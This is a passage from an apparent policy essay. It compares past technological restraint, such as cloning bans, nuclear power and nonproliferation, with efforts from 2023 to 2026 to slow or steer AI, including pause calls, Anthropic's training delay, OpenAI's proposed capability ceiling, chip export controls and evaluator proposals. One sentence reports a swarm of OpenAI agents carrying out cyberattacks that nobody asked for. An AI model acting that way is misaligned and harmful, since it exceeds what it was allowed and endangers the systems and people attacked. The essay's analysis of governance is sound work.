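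**Human cloning and heritable gene editing.** Governments have forbidden the use of cloning and gene editing to create children, but have not banned the underlying techniques. Since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, many countries have outlawed cloning to produce a child, and nobody is known to have done it. Restraint was less complete on editing the genes of embryos, which pass the changes on to their descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Laboratories still clone animals, and doctors use gene editing to treat patients in ways that their children won't inherit.

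**Nuclear power.** AI Impacts dates resistance in the United States to 1964, when a power company cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011, after Fukushima, to close its reactors. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made American plants about 10 times as expensive to build, and that resistance in some countries has each year cost tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths. Societies can evidently turn down a valuable technology, though they may be wrong to do so.

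Resistance to building nuclear plants also slowed improvements in the technology. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost of a new plant by the same percentage. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less. High costs then became another reason not to build.

**Renewable energy.** Acemoglu credits subsidies with helping to make renewable energy cheaper. They used the same process in reverse, because manufacturers learned to cut costs as they produced more. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production, and at that rate ten doublings cut costs by almost 90%. Drago considers this one of the most profound examples of differential technological development in history.

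It has not yet replaced fossil fuels. Lovely wrote in 2025 that they still provided 82% of the world's energy. Subsidies made it easier to close coal plants, but closing them still took deliberate action. In the United States, a Sierra Club campaign helped to shut more than a third of the country's coal plants in five years.

### Does a decisive advantage always win?

Barnett and colleagues hold that societies can't forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider nuclear weapons the true test of this claim, since nothing else is nearly as destructive.

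Several of the six cases fit this rule. Nuclear power had substitutes, and human cloning offered no quick advantage. Biologists soon resumed the experiments they had paused, and those experiments proved extremely useful. The Soviet breach also fits if Soviet leaders believed that biological weapons would give them a large advantage.

Nuclear weapons fit the rule that somebody will build a decisive technology, but not the stronger rule, suggested by Healey's remark, that every country able to build one will do so. A determinist can reply that many countries had a substitute, because an ally's bomb protected them. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite a study by Bleek and Lorber which supports the view that security guarantees reduce a country's incentive to develop its own weapons. That would explain Germany and Japan, but it works less well for Sweden, which was neutral, or for South Africa, which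 destroyed finished weapons without gaining a new protector. South Africa's government did feel safer as the Cold War ended, but then the bomb's value depended on who a country's enemies were as well as on what the bomb could do.

This makes it hard to judge beforehand whether an advantage will be decisive. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Kennedy a secret study that named eight countries which might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. According to the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, China and Israel did so within that period, and India and South Africa did so later. McNamara had far better information than most people who now make predictions about AI, but the other four countries turned out not to want the bomb enough to build it.

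By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had huge nuclear arsenals, so neither needed biological weapons such as anthrax to deter the other. The United States gave its biological weapons up, but the Soviet Union built more.

People also fail to notice technologies that will matter. Lovely writes that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, an early language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but nobody knew that training such a model was worthwhile. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. If AI turns out to be decisive, DARPA gave it up without realising its importance.

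Barnett and colleagues also mention three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. All three technologies were useful but also easy to copy, unlike enriched uranium. Ease of copying may therefore explain these failures just as well as the size of the advantage they offered.

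The history of renewables raises another problem for the rule. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can give up a technology when a good substitute exists, but they treat the substitute as either available or not. Solar power became a substitute for coal partly because of subsidies. So investing early enough in an alternative may make it easier to give up a technology that looks impossible to abandon.

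### What the record leaves out

Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because we forget technologies that nobody built. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, for example, but few know of the much larger one that Teller proposed. When people come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have. Some decisions not to build a technology may have left no records.

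The opposite bias is to see restraint in projects that people dropped because they were useless, expensive or dull. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But petrol cars could also travel further and refuel faster, which would matter for touring regardless of their image. The three countries that gave up death dust did so even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. That might be because their leaders found it repugnant, or because they already had better weapons.

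Secrecy makes restraint look more common than it is. In 1985 a historian could easily have listed biological weapons as a success for restraint, because the Soviet Union was still hiding its programme. Herzog (2025) describes a growing contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and those that help others detect them. If concealment improves faster than detection, some of today's apparent restraint may turn out to be cheating.

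Even a complete and accurate list of the times societies held back a technology would not show how often restraint works, because that also depends on how often they went ahead. If half of Maas's 160 candidates are genuine, societies have held back 80 times. That would be 80% of the time if they faced 100 comparable choices, but only 1% if they faced 8,000. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts has tried to count the cases where societies went ahead, and AI Impacts deliberately chose promising cases of restraint.

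Individual cases are more informative when there is evidence that the people in charge expected the technology to work and to benefit them. South Africa meets that standard better than most because it had already built nuclear bombs before giving them up. Such cases show that restraint is possible, though they can't establish how likely it is.

### How AI compares

**What people would give up.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could be useful in almost every industry, as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. AI companies can also keep more of the value they create. A nuclear plant that replaces a coal plant saves the lives of people who never pay for the cleaner air, but an AI company can charge its users. Lovely replies that fossil fuels should be harder to give up than AGI, because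 the world already depends on them and nobody yet depends on AGI. People could also keep the AI systems they already have. Lovely's reply is a good argument for acting early, since it will lose force if businesses come to rely on each new generation of models.

**Substitutes** for AGI would be the narrower or more passive tools that Aguirre and Acemoglu recommend, but Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to outcompete them. Maas notes that governments found it easier to drop projects that needed years of work, had an uncertain payoff and yielded no profitable products along the way. Unlike the developers of a nuclear-powered aircraft, which is worth nothing until it flies, AI companies can sell every model they make on the way to AGI and use the revenue to train the next one.

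**Visibility.** Breaches of an AI agreement would be easiest to see during training, which requires the scarce chips on which Aguirre bases his plan. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Robichaud thinks inspectors could locate the data centres. Horowitz and Kahn are less hopeful, because smugglers have already taken many restricted chips to China and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. AI Impacts adds that, from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

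A trained model is a file that people can copy, so controlling it is more like controlling encryption software than uranium. An agreement to limit training would therefore be much more likely to succeed than one to stop trained models from spreading.

The biologists of 1974 belonged to a small field that relied heavily on public grants, and hardly any companies were selling products based on their work. The leading AI companies, by contrast, stand to lose a great deal of money by holding back. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering could work for AI, because so many researchers have already built careers in it.

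Partial success would be worth more for some targets than for others. Nuclear non-proliferation counts as a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have no room for even one violation, since AI Impacts warns that a single powerful system could put the whole world at risk. Limits on the pace or use of AI don't have to be perfect to help. The Asilomar rules made most laboratories safer even if a few scientists ignored them.

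Robichaud tells people worried about AI not to despair if the first rules are weak, because the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strict. Governments tightened them after India's test in 1974 and again after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. But if powerful AI is only a few years away, governments won't have three decades, and they may not get a warning as easy to survive as India's test.

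Horowitz and Kahn identify another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which could make restraint easier. Even a crude, old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's military and economic value rises gradually with its performance. They offer this as a reason not to copy nuclear treaties, but it is also a reason to doubt that Barnett and colleagues' rule applies to AI yet, because a country slightly behind its rivals in AI is not defenceless and can still be somewhat cautious. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. A country that held back alone would then have much more to lose.

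## Have attempts to slow or redirect AI worked?

People have been trying to steer today's AI for less than four years, whereas the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took about three decades to become strict. So far there are many proposals for slowing AI down but hardly any laws that would do so. Most of the binding rules concern how people use AI, what developers must disclose or who may buy AI chips.

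### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused.

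No leading laboratory agreed to a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter, not promising a pause.

Governments did start to act in other ways. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or release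 a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. The letter may have helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before anyone signed it.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

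This is a good objection to pausing for laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time for rules and inspections, which do not require a dangerous model to study. Three years later those were still missing. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. In the statement, which now has 1,171 signatories, they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the speed of AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

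Governments could have developed those tools after 2023 even without a pause. They did not, which is evidence that time alone is not enough.

### How Dario Amodei changed his mind

Amodei has written about slowing AI several times since 2025, so we can date his change of position quite precisely. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called AI's progress "inexorable", but thought people could change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and how AI reaches the public. His priority was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which he wanted to mature before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

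So he thought people could choose AI's direction and use, and to some extent its pace, but not whether anyone builds it. He thought that strict controls on chip exports could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that it could use up part of this lead making AI safer. He expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible if the two countries drew level.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did so, authoritarian states would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade or force those states to stop. He thought only a "slight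 moderation" of AI development was possible, and that this depended on keeping chips from autocracies.

By June Amodei wanted tougher regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block unsafe releases, modelled on US aviation regulation.

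In "We must slow the pace", published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He also answered his own question about what to do with the extra time, saying that researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thought that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

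Both reasons concern how dangerous AI has become. His objection in January was that rivals would never stop, and greater danger removes that objection only if the rivals notice it too. Some rivals apparently did notice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recounts that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the September proposal within hours, although Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. But agreeing with an essay requires very little of a chief executive.

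Amodei's position also changed less than the quotations suggest. In January he already hoped that democracies could use a lead over China to build AI more carefully, and in September he still wanted to keep that lead. He added a demand that the leading companies slow down soon and together, and an attempt at coordination with China, which he had considered nearly hopeless in January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern it. He rejects the comparison with rolling dice that have a fixed chance of disaster. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no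 longer believed people could build AI safely.

These views are compatible, because a developer can make its own model safer without anyone's permission, while a worldwide pause needs the consent of people who Amodei does not expect will agree. But only his point about authoritarian states is about whether a pause is feasible. His other two points are reasons not to want one, and they would not persuade anyone who thinks safe superintelligence is many years away.

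### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic would take on its own. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer and protect it from theft. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to work such as security and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). Eadicicco (2026) added in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public for the time being.

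Like Anthropic, OpenAI has slowed down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after a security failure. Competition therefore leaves companies some room for caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not punish it for slowing down. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will always insist on speed.

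*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei: "A six-week delay is very substantial." He estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that China is rarely more than six to twelve months behind them. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead over American rivals in six weeks.

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model developed at the AI Futures Project to estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers are still looking for better methods during the delay, and they can use whatever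 they find when the run begins.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the resulting delays, which are all very uncertain and assume that companies apply each waiting period to every new model.

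| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The effect of a wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's researchers work twice as fast with their existing model as they would without AI, and that a new model would let them work three times as fast. If they wait 14 days before using it, they do work that would take 28 days without AI, instead of 42. They can make up the difference in less than five days with the new model. But if the new model would make them ten times as fast, they lose work that would take 112 days without AI, and making it up takes more than 11 days. So the same wait slows research most when AI is improving itself fastest, which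 is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by the 14-day wait. He had already compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He optimistically assumes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

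The trial also has a loophole, because Anthropic's researchers may use the new model for safety work during the wait, and some safety work also makes a model more capable. Someone outside the company would have to check whether their work was having that effect. Lifland still thinks the trial is worthwhile, partly because it gives a company practice at pacing.

### A ceiling on intelligence

OpenAI made a different proposal on the day Amodei's essay came out. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control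 even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

Such an agreement needs a measure of intelligence. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

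OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, a small difference for such a large gain in ability. With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1.

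On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures and raised two objections. Each laboratory measures loss on different code, so nobody can compare the results. Loss also measures a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can make it much more capable. Kaplan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A ceiling based on loss would not have distinguished between them. Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

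Outside evaluators could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes perplexity as only part of the basis for Pachocki's limits, so laboratories could combine it with tests of finished models. The more serious gap is that neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks, as The Rupture Brief points out. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the laboratories.

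Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the employees' statement in July. Four months later they were arguing in public about what to measure. This is some progress, because nobody can enforce a limit on AI development without a way to measure it.

### Which measures bind anyone?

Most of the measures aimed at pace are requests, proposals or promises.

| Target | Measure | Date | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
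| Whether | Call for a ban on superintelligence | October 2025 | Nobody |
| Pace | Pause letter | March 2023 | Nobody |
| Pace | Employees' statement | July 2026 | Nobody |
| Pace | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | November 2026 | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Pace | OpenAI's proposed limits | November 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Pace, mainly in China | American chip export controls | Since October 2022 | Chip makers and exporters, by law |
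| Direction | California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The largest developers, by law |
| Direction and use | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Six companies, but not by law |
| Use | American-Chinese dialogue on AI | Since September 2026 | Nobody |
| Use | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Planned for 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Use | EU duties for high-risk AI | From December 2027 | Companies and public bodies, by law |
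| Use | EU ban on "nudification" apps | Since 2 December 2026 | Companies, by law |

The Future of Life Institute organised the call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports building it. No country with a leading AI company has adopted such a ban.

President Trump signed the White House Accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord does not limit what the companies may train or how fast they may train it.

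Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The text does allow that governments might one day turn its measures into law. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

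SB 53 is much more modest than Amodei's proposals, but it is law. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A company that ignores its published plan can be fined up to $1 million. That is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion, though the bad publicity might hurt it more.

The export controls are the most forceful measure in the table. They forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China without a licence, and companies that break them risk heavy penalties. But they are meant to slow China, not the whole field, and American companies can buy the chips that China cannot. A government can also relax them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.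 Amodei wants Congress to tighten the rules, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports.

Talks with China have produced less. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't say what they were. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America, no written statement after the meeting included this.

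On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Such an agreement could help later negotiators, but countries usually sign texts of this kind because each remains free to interpret them.

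The European Union's AI Act shows that even a binding law can be delayed. It imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" AI, including systems that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect on time. Legislators evidently found it much easier to ban a use that hardly anyone defends than to burden thousands of ordinary businesses.

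### Has AI slowed down?

Measures of AI's pace conflict. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth has slowed, although sales are still rising very fast. Pacing can't explain the slowdown, because the figures run only to mid-2026, before either company delayed a training run. Sixfold growth is also easier to achieve when an industry is small.

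Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch said in its 11 November newsletter that the new score was above the trend.

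In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR found a much sharper acceleration. Using OpenAI's published figures, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual relationship between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown. The calculation covers one company's loss on one kind of text, and Kaplan's objections to loss as a measure of capability apply too. But none of these figures suggests that capabilities were growing more slowly by November.

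Pacing has hardly begun, so it is too early to conclude that it has failed. Only 12 weeks passed between Amodei's September essay and 5 December. The index normally rises 14 points a year, or about three points in 12 weeks. Even if all progress had stopped on the day he published, the best score would now be only about three points below the trend, which is less than the gap between the last two records. If progress had halved, the difference would be less than two points, too small to distinguish from chance. After a full year at half speed, the gap would be seven points and much easier to see.

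Effects also take time to appear. The models companies released in November resulted from decisions they had made months earlier, and customers won't see the result of Anthropic's six-week delay until 2027. Cloud companies order chips and build data centres years ahead.

Even with more data, we would not know how fast AI would have advanced without the delays. If AI is speeding up its own development, companies could hold back considerably and still progress faster than last year. An index based on released models could also give a false impression of success. Anthropic has paused general releases, so its public scores may stop rising for a while even if its internal models keep improving. To know whether pacing works, researchers will need figures on unreleased models, so companies will have to publish those figures or give outsiders access.

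### Who should set the pace?

Karpf doubts that those outsiders would be independent. Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervision, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would be more like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who were supposed to audit the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply to join them.

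Karpf wrote this in September. In November Amodei called for a law that would require evaluators at all frontier companies and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. That addresses Karpf's point about legal force, but not about pay or who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic also left some of METR's evidence out of a published report, which suggests that evaluators need a legal right to publish.

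Sacks objects from the opposite side. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Established companies often do gain from complicated rules, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and evaluators would add costs for any company about to catch up with the leaders. But the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never be subject to them, and a waiting period would hurt the company with the best model most. Amodei also opposes limits on companies' liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company trying to capture its regulators would more likely ask for one weak national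 law. The accord that Sacks praised lets companies police themselves, which gives them more control over the rules than Amodei's plan would.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and the states but rejects the strategy behind the plan. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company shows rivals that caution is good for business. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. He is more concerned that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, which encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is building.

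There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. Anthropic invited embedded evaluators in mid-September, and by the end of the month five other companies had signed an accord that includes outside auditors. However, the accord doesn't promise those auditors the employee-like access that Anthropic offered, and Trump was also involved in it. But Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic, and that some of them blame the company for pushing the industry closer to self-improving AI.

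Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need to reduce the risk from AI. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would reduce it greatly. If he is right, American companies might find most of that time by slowing down together and using up their lead over China, especially if export controls lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far more than any American lead could provide. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. On Lifland's view, talks with China therefore matter more than anything the companies do alone. So far, those talks have produced a channel for reporting incidents and an unwritten understanding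 about weapons.

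## How do claims of inevitability and of choice affect public opinion and policy?

Governments are unlikely to negotiate a slowdown if their leaders and voters think one is impossible. Many scholars therefore argue that people who call AI inevitable make it harder to steer. Researchers have described at length how people talk about AI's future. They have measured the effects of that talk on listeners much less often, and have hardly ever traced its effects on laws or investment.

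### How writers and governments describe AI's future

Much of this research uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of what technology will bring, which guides policy and investment. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and politics, defined imaginaries in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". One person's forecast can become an imaginary if ministries, companies and universities plan their budgets around it.

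In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev looked for determinism in three influential texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents technology and free markets as the way to abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's present harms, wants marginalised communities to have a say in what researchers build and the ability to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy that text proposes.

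The "unless" matters because an inevitability claim is about what will happen whatever people now decide, while MIRI and DAIR both ask for decisions that would prevent the outcome they fear. Their warnings are conditional, like a doctor telling a patient that they will die without an operation. All three texts do express great confidence in one remedy, which could lead readers to overlook others. Three texts are also a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev did not investigate how such ideas reach policymakers.

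In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, all written before ChatGPT. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but planned to develop it in different ways. So a government can believe that it has no choice about whether AI arrives and still choose its direction and use.

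Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such strategies create a "lock-in". A government that has promised great benefits and spent public money has to show results, which gives it a reason to spend more. This is plausible, but the documents show only what governments promised. To measure lock-in, researchers would have to estimate how much governments would have spent without the promises.

### How a forecast can help to come true

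In 1948 Robert Merton described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

Forecasts about AI could work in a similar way through investment, hiring and policy. Investors who expect AGI soon will pay for more chips, so companies can train larger models. Students who expect the best jobs to be in AI will study machine learning. A government that expects a rival to build AGI may fund its own project. All of these speed up AI progress, which then seems to confirm the forecast.

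A forecast can help make itself true when each person's best choice depends on what others do. Suppose an AI project needs $60 billion, and ten investors could each contribute $10 billion. Those who invest make a profit if at least six do, and lose their money otherwise. An investor who expects five others to join should join too, while one who expects only three others should stay out. If all ten invest, or none do, no investor would gain by switching alone, so a forecast that all ten believe can determine which happens. But if the project can't work technically, they will lose their money however confident they were.

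A confident forecast can help people coordinate, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers later used his prediction as a timetable, because each expected its suppliers and rivals to keep to it. DARPA also had high hopes for its thinking machines, but gave up on them.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a possible case in AI policy. After the release of ChatGPT, the view spread in American policy circles that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Officials combined these ideas with an older story about a race with China, and decided to stop China from getting there first by restricting its supply of chips. However, the United States had imposed its first broad chip controls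 in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so forecasts that spread afterwards can't explain that decision. They may help explain why officials later tightened the controls.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If enough people believe a warning that AI will destroy most office jobs, legislators may protect those jobs, and the warning will then look mistaken.

### Experiments on what people read about AI

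Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether telling people that AI is inevitable, rather than that its course is open, changes their support for slowing or regulating it. Several researchers have tested related messages.

The closest test involved managers who might decide whether a company uses AI. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz gave about 500 Americans with management experience two cases to judge, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to approve loans (*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, 2020). Between the cases, a random third read an essay arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, another third read that AI can still be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

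Managers who read the essay saying bias was unavoidable were 0.28 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI than those who read nothing, and rated lawsuits as more likely by 0.19. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.) Managers who read the other essay were more willing to adopt AI, by 0.19. In both cases the existing human process was more unequal than the AI, so the first essay pushed managers towards the less equal option.

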